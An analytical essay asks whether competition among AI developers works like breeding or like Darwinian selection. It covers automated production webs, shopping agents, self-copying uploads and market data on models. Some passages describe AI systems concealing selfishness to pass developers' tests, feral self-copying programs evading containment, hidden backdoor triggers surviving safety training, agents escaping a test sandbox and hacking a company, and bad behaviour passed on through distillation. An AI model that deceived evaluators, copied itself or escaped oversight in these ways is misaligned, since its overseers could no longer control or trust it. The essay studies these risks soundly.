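People could also keep their money but lose influence over how companies spend. In "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined companies that automate their management and then find it quicker to deal with other automated companies. They trade materials, construction work and electricity, and can eventually produce everything they need among themselves. Critch called this a production web. None of the companies intends harm, but together they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air.

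Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that would lead firms in this direction. Companies that insist on close human supervision would be slower than those that let AI choose investments and suppliers. Developers can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and obey safety rules for human workers but have few equivalent obligations for AI. A company that expects to automate a job soon also has little reason to train people to do it, and the resulting shortage of trained workers makes automation more necessary.

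The usual reply is that every chain of purchases ends with a human buyer. Suppose a family buys £100 of bread. The baker paid a miller £60 for flour, the miller paid a farmer £30 for wheat, and the farmer paid £10 for fertiliser. Half of the £200 in sales was between companies, yet the family's £100 paid for all of it. Even if AI ran the bakery, the mill and the farm, all three would fail if people stopped eating bread. A large volume of trade between machines therefore does not show that the machines have stopped serving people.

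The reply is weaker when companies buy from one another in order to expand, as Moravec's robot industries do. If such a group has its own land and energy, it can keep growing after households stop buying. Expansion alone is weak evidence that the companies have stopped serving people, because investors often wait years for a return. But if no person can eventually claim the proceeds and spend them, the companies have come under Darwinian selection.

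Most AI agents tested so far are a long way from this point, because they shop on behalf of people. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect that agents able to carry out long, complex tasks with little direct oversight may spread across the economy within the coming decade. If these agents bought exactly what their users would have bought, companies would face the same selection as before, but the available experiments suggest that agents buy differently.

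*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compares how human shoppers and AI agents playing customers used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. An agent and a person chose exactly the same product in only 1.3% of cases. That figure alone does not prove that the agents chose badly, since two people would often choose different products too. The tasks in which agents were free to buy nothing are more revealing, because the agents still put something in the basket in 76 of 80 sessions. The agents also described the assistant more positively than people did, and with less variation, so a company that relied on them to test its products could miss complaints from real customers.

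*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) uses a framework called ACES to measure what causes AI shopping agents to pick one product over another. A product's position on the page had a large effect, which changing the interface did not easily remove, and different models favoured different positions. The researchers warn that agents may miss small advantages in price or rating, and that upgrading a model can change its choices enough to force sellers to rewrite their listings. A seller could therefore suddenly gain or lose customers even though neither the product nor what customers want has changed.

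AI buyers may also favour other AI systems. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) tested this with pairs of texts about the same consumer product or scientific paper, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A second language model then chose between the items based on these texts. For both products and papers, the models choosing mostly picked the item that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had described. The researchers also asked people to choose, to check whether the model-written texts were simply better. They concluded that AI agents with economic power might discriminate against humans in general.

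Buyers would not necessarily end up with worse products. A human seller can ask a model to write the listing, and once every seller does this, the preference no longer gives anyone an advantage. People who write listings for a living would lose work, as would anyone who could not afford a model or did not know they needed one. The harm would be harder to avoid where the text is itself the product, as with a novel or a job application.

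It would matter more for selection if each model preferred its own writing. If the most popular shopping model favoured listings it had written, sellers would have a reason to use it too, and its developer would earn more money to build its successors, so the model's lineage would be helping to select itself. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the data from *AI-AI Bias*, finds no detectable preference of this kind. The models prefer model-written text, whichever model wrote it.

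These experiments show agents serving their users imperfectly, which is different from serving themselves. A household that keeps getting bad kettles can switch to another agent, so market selection also acts on the agents. But this selection is weak because users, like Darwin's breeders, can hardly select for what they can't see. A customer will notice a broken kettle but not the slightly cheaper one that the agent overlooked. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* calls for platforms and regulators to monitor such effects, which would make some of them visible.

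*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two accounts of gradual disempowerment, one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the other by Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. But advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids and political stability. If mass unemployment led to unrest, or to governments seizing data centres, progress could stall while companies still needed human workers and customers. The same process could resume afterwards, however, unless the interruption changed who owns or controls the machines.

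### When workers can be copied

The selector could change even if people kept their incomes and did all the buying. In "If Uploads Come First" (1994), Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, considered what would happen if engineers could scan a human brain and run it as software, which he called an upload. An upload could do a person's job, and anyone with a spare computer could copy it along with its skills. Hanson expected the number of uploads to grow until competition pushed their wages down to about the cost of running them.

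He also saw that uploads would differ in how willing they were to make copies. Some would refuse to create a copy that faced a life of hard work at low pay, and others would accept. Employers might be equally happy with both kinds, but the willing ones would multiply.

Suppose eager uploads copy themselves whenever the copy will earn more than its running cost, while reluctant ones do so only if it will earn more than twice that. Let the wage, measured in running costs, be 10,000 divided by the number of uploads. With 500 of each kind, the wage is 10, so both kinds multiply. At 2,500 of each, the wage has fallen to 2, and the reluctant uploads stop copying themselves. The eager ones continue until there are 10,000 uploads and the wage is 1. By then 7,500 uploads, or 75%, are eager. If demand then doubles, the wage rises to 2, which is still too low for the reluctant uploads. The eager ones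 fill all the new jobs and come to make up 87.5% of all uploads.

Market and Darwinian selection act on different traits here. Customers determine which skills spread, because only useful uploads earn enough to pay for copies. Among equally skilled uploads, those more willing to copy themselves become more common. Giving purchases more weight would not protect the reluctant uploads, because customers have no preference between them and the willing ones. Every customer could be satisfied while the workforce filled up with uploads that cared about little except copying themselves.

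Copying also removes some of the room that Dutta and Radner found in markets for firms that don't maximise profit. In their model, such firms can find investors as long as competitors need some time, however short, to imitate the most productive firm. The argument that markets select for profit holds only if anyone can replicate the best firm instantly and without limit. Human firms are far from meeting that condition, but a firm made entirely of software could come much closer. Its investors would then have less reason to accept lower profits so that its workers could take Sundays off.

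The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this worry in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). People spend much of their time on friendship, art, games and other things they value for their own sake. These activities may have helped our ancestors to reproduce, for instance by showing off health or intelligence, but Bostrom saw no guarantee that they would remain an advantage. Minds that dropped them could do more work and make more copies of themselves. He also suggested that uploads might replace parts of their minds with standard, more efficient modules until nobody conscious was left, while the economy kept producing.

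Hanson's uploads begin as people, who could plausibly claim the right to copy themselves and keep their wages. But when a company owns a program, the law lets the company decide how many copies to run and take the earnings, so a program's eagerness to multiply would gain it nothing unless its owner wanted more copies. That puts copyable workers back under market selection, or at least under breeding by their owners. A government could also let uploads own themselves but require a licence for each copy, or set a minimum wage of, say, three times the running cost. In the example, with demand at its original level, that minimum wage would stop all copying at about 3,333 uploads, half of them reluctant.

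A country that refused to set such a limit would have cheaper labour than its neighbours, and its uploads could soon outnumber everyone else's. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, could control this kind of evolution. A singleton would also be dangerous, since nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. A narrower agreement covering computers instead of minds might be enough, because every copy has to run on hardware, and inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can count the programs inside it.

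## Is competition among AI firms closer to breeding or to natural selection?

Hanson and Bostrom worried about minds that could decide to copy themselves. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that selection is dangerous even before machines can make that decision. He wrote that companies and armies that hand decisions to the most effective AI agents will beat those that don't, and that the most effective agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly constrained by morality. He thought this competition already amounts to natural selection, which usually makes creatures selfish and so should make AI selfish too.

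Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because Lewontin's conditions can hold in both. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference matters little to the theory, but they consider it decisive for predicting what kind of AI will emerge. They start from the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

That idea comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He places evolving populations in an imaginary space with several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Animals that pass on small inherited differences lie near the Darwinian end. Empires lie further away because they grow and shrink without clearly having offspring. Most computer viruses also lie further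 away because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

The table compares a typical animal population with AI models on the dimensions that matter most to Boudry and Friederich's argument.

| Dimension | Typical animal population | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Mostly engineers' decisions |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large |
| Source of inherited traits | Parents | Earlier models, competitors' models and published research |
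| Selector | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

Animal and plant cells make no more than about one lasting error in every ten billion letters of DNA they copy, and natural selection acts on those errors. Computers copy a model's files almost perfectly, so nearly all the differences between models are ones that people intended. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, so they can make large changes or start from scratch.

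Companies also borrow ideas from one another, especially when a competitor publishes its model. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when traits spread between lineages in this way, presumably because a good idea can then outlive the lineage that produced it.

But being less Darwinian does not make a process safer. Bacteria often acquire resistance to antibiotics by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an AI system might similarly work out what it needs to survive and then find code that provides it. Such a system would be less Darwinian than a rabbit on Godfrey-Smith's scale, but it would adapt much faster. Only the last of the table's four rows gives a reason to expect unselfish machines.

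### Who does the selecting

People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Lewontin's conditions all hold, yet the result is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts for AI. Boudry and Friederich accept that biologists can describe cocker spaniel genes as manipulating people into copying them by producing floppy ears, but they find this description pointless here, because the breeders' taste already explains the ears.

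Boudry and Friederich compare AI companies to breeders. OpenAI's staff decided to build GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich also expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

Hendrycks would answer that competition leaves developers little choice. In reply, Boudry and Friederich cite two industries that became safer while companies competed. Airlines advertise their safety records, and security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although its early critics expected competition to erode safety standards.

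The comparison with airlines is imperfect because a passenger who chooses an unsafe airline risks their own life, whereas someone who buys an unsafe AI system may mainly put other people at risk. Customers will therefore put less pressure on AI firms to be safe, and safety will depend more on laws. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that laws may also be harder to write for AI. Regulators know the main ways a reactor can fail, but nobody can list everything that could go wrong with a machine that does almost any job.

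Engineers don't fully understand how their models work, but this doesn't make their selection blind. Breeders knew nothing about DNA and still got most of what they wanted, although their selection sometimes went badly wrong, as when potato growers accidentally produced poisonous varieties.

Developers face a difficulty that potato growers did not, since an AI system might understand the test and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the system is already selfish, which selection was supposed to explain. They add that selection would be responsible for the selfishness only if deceptive systems became more selfish over many generations without the designers responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

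A made-up example illustrates such a reason. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 900 are cooperative, 90 are openly selfish and 10 are selfish but conceal it. The test removes the 90 openly selfish models, so the selfish share falls from 10% to about 1%. The 10 concealers have no advantage over the cooperative models, which also pass. Now suppose the concealers are also more capable, so developers base 1.5 times as many successors on each concealer as on each cooperative model. If the successors inherit the concealment and the test never improves, concealers will make up about 39% of all models after ten generations.

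Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems, which would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, would probably evolve to resist being switched off, provided the copies varied. They cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. Somebody might set up such a contest on purpose, or release AI systems into one by mistake.

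Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection would stay blind for long even then, because superintelligent machines would presumably plan their own development. They see no reason why such machines would submit to bumbling trial and error. Moravec had already given a reason, since he expected even a superintelligence to foresee the results of its plans only dimly.

### What training selects

Eric Drexler, who wrote *Comparative Ecology* with Miller, focuses less on who selects AI than on what the selection acts on in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, which have to stay alive to reproduce, so all their abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers select the parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine its output), designs and training methods that perform best on a task, and training does not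 normally reward a system for continuing to exist.

Most training doesn't even need a population. Developers use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error and then moves the parameter in the direction that reduces it. For one parameter *w*, the rule is

*w*ₙₑ𝓌 = *w* − *η* × d*L*/d*w*,

where *L* is the error and *η* sets the size of the step. Suppose *w* is 3, the best value is 5 and the error is (*w* − 5)². The slope d*L*/d*w* is then −4, and with a step size of 0.1 the parameter moves to 3.4. The model has improved without leaving offspring or outliving a rival. Drexler adds that even a useless intermediate version of a model helps to show which way to go next, whereas an organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing.

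He also questions whether there is an individual that could evolve a wish to survive. An AI product may combine dozens of models that run only when needed for a task. If many copies of a system share what they learn, that knowledge can persist even if any one copy does not.

Drexler still sees risks in AI. Models learn from text by people who want to live and gain power, so they can imitate such behaviour. He worries most that selection for pleasing people will work too well, as it has with social media, where companies optimised for engagement and produced addiction and polarisation. Butler's treatise made a similar complaint about buyers.

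The argument applies better to training than to what happens afterwards. Companies also keep some finished models on sale and withdraw others, which is selection among whole systems. By Price's formula, any inherited trait correlated with staying on sale will become more common, even if nobody makes survival a goal. But as long as customers determine which models stay on sale, those traits will mostly be ones that attract customers, which raises Drexler's worry about pleasing people rather than Hendrycks's about selfishness.

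### Breeders and ecosystems

The virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. The first is breeding, and the second is close to Darwinian selection in the narrow sense. They expect ecosystems to produce cheating, parasitism and deception because these appear even in very simple digital experiments.

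One such experiment is Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. The experimenters don't specify what the programs should be good at. Digital evolution of this kind has produced parasites, parasites of parasites and arms races, although the programs stay inside the experimenters' computers.

Hendrycks claims that AI already evolves in this way, whereas Müller and colleagues argue only that developers are moving towards it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts their distinction but disputes that developers are moving in that direction. Quillette published a version of his essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

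Both sides discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* traces it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed a hypothetical AI that would change its code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so Sakana AI and a laboratory at the University of British Columbia used tests instead. The program picks a coding agent from its archive, has a language model write a new version, and runs that version on benchmarks to see whether it can do anything new and useful.

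Müller and colleagues consider this a step towards an ecosystem, because the process is open-ended and improves the system's ability to write code. Boudry replies that people set the benchmarks. These are SWE-bench, which requires agents to fix software bugs, and Polyglot, a collection of coding problems. An agent's results on them largely determine whether it produces offspring.

Boudry is right that this is breeding, because researchers wrote the rule for choosing which agents to copy, supplied the computers and set the standard of success. Unlike sheep bred for wool, however, an agent bred for coding becomes better at the work of producing its successors. The lineage may therefore improve faster and faster, but only in ways that raise its benchmark scores.

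Selection by benchmark may not push agents in the direction people want. A benchmark with a loophole could do as much damage as the payment rule in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, which rewarded only length. The Darwin Gödel Machine would begin to resemble Tierra only if its agents could change the benchmarks or get computing time regardless of their scores.

### Many breeders

People outside AI companies also select among models. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that he and Friederich assume central control. They write that with users, hobbyists and competitors all choosing which versions to copy, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company might select for docility, but a social media platform might then select for engagement,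 or a criminal for skill at attack.

Boudry answers that breeding has rarely been centrally directed. Thousands of farmers produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages through separate and often unconscious decisions. Criminals who breed an AI for attack are still breeding it, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He also argues that many breeders with different aims make it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish, since dog breeders have bred dogs for many different traits.

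Boudry is right again by the three tests, because each new copy exists only after a person has decided to make it. An open-weight model that nobody wants stays an unused file. His point about diversity is weaker. Dog breeders disagree about size, coat and temperament, but spammers, shopkeepers and generals may all prefer the more capable of two AI systems. Capability would then increase in nearly every lineage, even if the people choosing the systems disagreed about everything else. If capability makes AI harder to control, having many different people choose would not help control it.

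### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues argue that a farmer who breeds cows for milk or maize for size can decide which animals and plants reproduce. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that thousands of years of breeding have made domestic animals more controllable. AI developers, however, select for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other species.

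Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have improved them for decades, and they now far outplay any grandmaster without having become harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance can only come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are good evidence that skill doesn't create ambition. But skill at chess wouldn't help a program that wanted to escape, whereas an AI system that writes software and finds security flaws might already have the skills it needed. Selection for capability can therefore make control harder without giving the system any new motive. It could also supply the reason Boudry and Friederich said was missing, if more capable models were also better at concealing what they would do.

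Developers try to catch such models by testing them. Boudry submitted a short version of his objections to *PNAS*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that as systems grow more complex, developers can judge them only by their behaviour, as breeders judge an animal by its appearance. Such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in ten million uses on average, a million trial runs would have about a 90% chance of revealing no such failure, but a billion uses after release would lead to about a hundred.

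In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years. A breeder's mistake produces a few bad litters, however, while an AI company can release a faulty model to millions of people at once.

The way companies respond to bad behaviour is better evidence for his view. They retrain models that deceive people, and newer models have scored better on tests of alignment, meaning how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. This improvement shows that developers are selecting against deception, but it shows less about how much deception remains, since a model good enough at concealment would also score well.

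### Containment that selects for evasion

Müller and colleagues compare attempts to control self-copying AI with the use of antibiotics, because any control that is less than fully effective gives the greatest advantage to whatever can get around it. Boudry accepts this, and also thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release.

Suppose 10,000 ordinary self-copying programs are spreading on the internet, along with 10 evasive ones that are better at hiding. Each week defenders remove 90% of the ordinary programs and half of the evasive ones, and the survivors then triple in number. After five weeks the total has fallen to about 100, but about three-quarters of those are evasive, and their number grows by half every week. By the eighteenth week there are more programs than at the start.

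Selection for evasion does not have to end this way. If survivors triple each week, defenders who remove more than two-thirds of every variant each week will eventually eliminate them all. The outcome depends on whether defenders can improve their methods before an evasive variant spreads widely. Boudry expects they usually will, because decades of conflict between computer viruses and antivirus software have not produced a true catastrophe. He would use docile AI to hunt down feral AI.

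A feral lineage would also start with whatever traits people had bred into it. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs, unlike wild wolves, descend from domestic dogs and still wag their tails. Feral AI might similarly stay fairly docile at first, but if docility got in the way of copying, selection would favour less docile copies.

Boudry adds that parasites seldom exterminate their hosts and predators seldom eat all their prey. But parasites and predators need the species they exploit, so their restraint offers little reassurance about machines that need only electricity and computers. Such machines would be competitors, like the placental mammals in Moravec's account of South America. The press release likewise warns that an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. Boudry notes that early humans drove several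 large animals to extinction, but he considers that a special case because those animals had no intelligent allies, while people would have domesticated AI on their side.

### Humans and AI as one unit

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the microbiologist Paul Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI might stop being rivals and evolve together. As each comes to depend on the other, selection could begin to act on the combination. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes this idea as still speculative and compares it to the merger of two microbes that formed the ancestor of all complex cells.

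Selection could act on the combination of human and AI only if children inherited the AI along with their genes. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks this would be simple to arrange. Parents would copy the algorithms from their own devices to their children's. The machines would not need to reproduce on their own, because a custom of handing down AI would be enough.

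In this arrangement, an AI would spread by helping or persuading its family to have more surviving children. This most resembles Butler's "machinate mammal" and its inherited mechanical limbs, and neither market selection nor self-copying describes it well.

The process would be very slow. Suppose half of all families have an AI that leads them to raise 10% more children than the others. After ten generations, or about 300 years, the descendants of those families would make up 72% of the population. AI companies release new models many times within one human generation, and most parents would probably want their children to have the latest one. If children get their AI from a company instead of inheriting their parents' version, the market determines which AI spreads. Rainey's proposal therefore depends on people keeping an old family model when better ones are on sale.

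### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of these arguments would disappear if everyone used the same definitions. Competition among AI firms can count as natural selection in Lewontin's broad sense, but not as Darwinian selection in the narrow sense, because people still decide which systems to build. It most resembles what Darwin called unconscious selection. Hendrycks can reasonably use the broad definition, but he bases his prediction about selfishness on cases that fit the narrow one.

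Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom as people bred cannabis for a stronger drug, which is another question about wording. Boudry treats it like the talk of manipulative spaniel genes. Both sides know that growers chose the plants and that the result can harm users, so they would make the same predictions about cannabis under either description.

The dispute over deception is only partly about wording. Müller and colleagues write that AI models already show skill at deceiving and that they keep hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour even after ordinary safety measures. Boudry prefers to speak of the appearance of deception, because a language model gains nothing from deceiving and is continuing a story in the style of its training text, whereas the genes for a moth's false eyes spread when the trick works. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over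 people wherever it came from. They are right as far as the person deceived is concerned, but Boudry's distinction matters for predicting whether deception will increase, since only a trait that helps its bearers multiply will spread by selection.

He goes further and writes that AI systems sit idle until someone asks them for something. A commenter objected that agents running on OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a system can do serious harm nobody asked for while pursuing an assigned task, but it is weak evidence that the agents had drives of their own, because they were working on a test that people had given them.

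The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty, a question that neither definitions nor experiments can settle. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want regulators to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that caution has drawbacks too, and blames the same principle for delaying nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Yet he supports the most urgent measure they propose, a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents.

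The main factual question is how close AI has come to reproducing without anyone deciding that it should. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves, and say this copying could allow evolution to begin, though it did not result from evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both a model and the whole system around it for the capacity to evolve.

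One possible measure of how close this competition is to natural selection is the share of running copies that nobody requested. If a company checked a thousand running copies of a model and found fifty that no person or customer had requested, 5% of the population would be reproducing outside human control. Regulators would also have to check whether those copies varied and passed on their differences, because identical copies could do a great deal of damage without evolving.

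## How does the market for AI decide which models survive?

An AI company stores a finished model as files and runs more copies of it when more customers want to use it. The company decides separately whether to build a successor, and it can switch off every copy at once even if many customers still want them. A model can succeed by having many copies in use or by having many later models derived from it, and it may do well in one way but badly in the other.

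### A small population

Only a few companies make the most capable models. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI led the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from a range of tests, and Meta came third. The research organisation Epoch AI has a similar measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had topped this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

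Companies keep selling models that no longer lead, but they replace them within months. The table shows Epoch AI's scores for two series of models.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.6 |
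| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 158.3 |

The models are named as if each descended from the last, but companies don't always disclose whether they trained a new model from the previous one or from scratch. OpenAI released all five GPT models in the table in under nine months. Epoch AI's margins of error are several points wide, so consecutive versions may be equally capable, but the gain from the start to the end of each series is fairly clear.

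Blind selection could hardly have produced such gains from so few models. If one random change in a thousand improves a model, and each of the 17 changes of leader had depended on one random change, the chance of even one improvement would have been under 2%. A million bacteria with the same odds would include about a thousand improved ones in the first generation, and selection could build on those over thousands more generations. AI models improve quickly because engineers choose changes they expect to work. Developers also test many more variants than they sell, but their own staff pick the winners. This adds to the breeding and leaves the market only a handful of finished models to choose from.

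Luck also matters more in a small population. Suppose three companies make all the leading models, and one company's model has an odd habit that customers neither like nor dislike. If two of the companies go bankrupt for reasons unrelated to the habit, there is a one in three chance that the habit becomes universal. Biologists call this drift. With three thousand companies, a habit found in a single model would almost never become universal this way.

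### Family trees of open models

The population of open models is much larger. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzes data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face. Many of these are altered versions of earlier models. Some are fine-tunes, which have been trained further for a particular purpose. Others are quantizations, which store the parameters less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper machines.

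Since developers usually name the model they started from, Laufer and colleagues could draw family trees of models. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. Developers made 18 models directly from Granite, but they used only two of those to make others.

The researchers compared related models using the descriptions that developers attach to them, which list details such as the licence, languages and task. They treated these descriptions as a kind of DNA. This is easier than comparing the parameters themselves, but two models with similar descriptions may behave quite differently.

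Models from the same family had more in common than models picked at random, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If a parent has 100 traits and 10 of them change at random in each child, a child shares 90 traits with its parent but only about 81 with a sibling, because their changes mostly differ. If the same 10 changes occur in both children, they share all 100 traits with each other but only 90 with the parent.

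The changes in the family trees run in consistent directions. The licence differed between parent and child in about 15% of 320,065 cases, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive to permissive licences. Some developers relaxed the terms even where the parent's licence seems to forbid it. Multilingual models tended to have English-only descendants. Documentation shrank to about half its length from parent to child, and around 30% of derived models had automatically generated documentation.

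Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressures from the market and from developers' habits explain these trends. That is plausible, but it is a different process from selection. They compared children with their parents, and children can differ from their parents even if every model has equally many offspring. Price's full formula separates the two processes:

Δx̄ = Cov(*w*, *x*) / w̄ + E(*w* Δ*x*) / w̄.

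The first term is the effect of selection, as in the worked example of machines A and B. In the second, Δ*x* is the difference between a parent and its offspring, and E means the average over all parents. Suppose 100 multilingual models have one child each, and 30 of the children support only English. All the parents have the same fitness, so the first term is zero. The second term is −0.3, so the share of multilingual models falls from 100% to 70% in one generation without any selection.

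In this example people redesigned the models, without having to choose among existing variants. Much of the evolution on Hugging Face may have happened this way. Müller and colleagues are right that users and hobbyists make open models look more like an ecosystem, with huge numbers and branching descent. But the consistent direction of change suggests that thousands of developers wanted similar things or used the same software tools, and it is not evidence that models were competing to reproduce.

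The most used model can also be very different from the one that reproduces most. The most downloaded model on the site detects explicit images, presumably because many websites need to filter them. The model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator that people like to adapt to their own styles and subjects.

### Traits that nobody chose

Developers can also pass traits from one model to another by *distillation*, training a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". A company might have its largest model answer a million questions and then train a small model to give the same answers. The small model will cost less to run and may keep much of the large one's skill. Since the student needs only the teacher's output, a developer can also distil a competitor's model by paying to use it, with or without the competitor's permission, so traits can cross from one lineage to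 another.

Some traits may pass from one model to another without anyone noticing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 on what they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, which did not mention cats. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, naming the cat as its favourite animal and giving answers like "Purrfect!"

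Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in an open model from Alibaba. The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. They argued that two models with nearly identical parameters respond to training in nearly the same way, so training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output also moves its parameters towards the teacher's. They also found that a teacher trained to behave badly could pass on bad behaviour through numbers.

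It is unclear how often this happens outside such experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a company that retrains all of a student's parameters may have little to worry about. The paper could test its explanation only on open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

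Where the effect does occur, it resembles genetic hitchhiking, in which a useless gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one. Suppose that developers distil 40 of the next 100 models from one popular teacher, and that half of those students pick up a quirk of the teacher's. A fifth of the new models would then have the quirk, although no buyer or developer wanted it and it did not help the models get copied. Reading the training data would not reveal the quirk, just as the numbers Cloud and colleagues used did not mention cats. Developers would have to think of that particular quirk and test the student for it.

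### What buyers pay for

The best public data on demand come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models through one account. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that customers there adopt a new model quickly and that its usage settles within weeks. Some new models mainly attract new users, while others mainly take users from competing models. Many apps use several models at once.

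In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) added data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and also found frequent turnover among the leading models. But most firms concentrate their use on one model, and the researchers think that firms using several are mostly experimenting. No single model dominates every use, and some applications need much more capable models than others, so different kinds of model can survive side by side.

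Price matters less than one might expect. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones that score equally well on tests. Yet their share of usage, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), has stayed below 30%, according to a passage from the same study quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Buyers of closed models may be paying for reliability, speed, legal guarantees, a familiar brand, or abilities that the tests miss.

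The difference in price also means that a model can be widely used and still earn little. If a closed model costs $10 per million tokens and an open one costs $1, and open models process 30% of all tokens, they bring in only about 4% of the money. Open models would then be a substantial minority of running copies, but their developers would have little revenue to train successors. An open lineage may therefore depend on a company that earns its money elsewhere, or on hobbyists who fine-tune existing models.

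In a 2026 version of the study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Firms have used much of the saving to buy better models. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, asator quotes the study's finding that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Buyers are thus selecting for capability in general, as several of Boudry's critics feared, though they do so because capable models are more useful to them.

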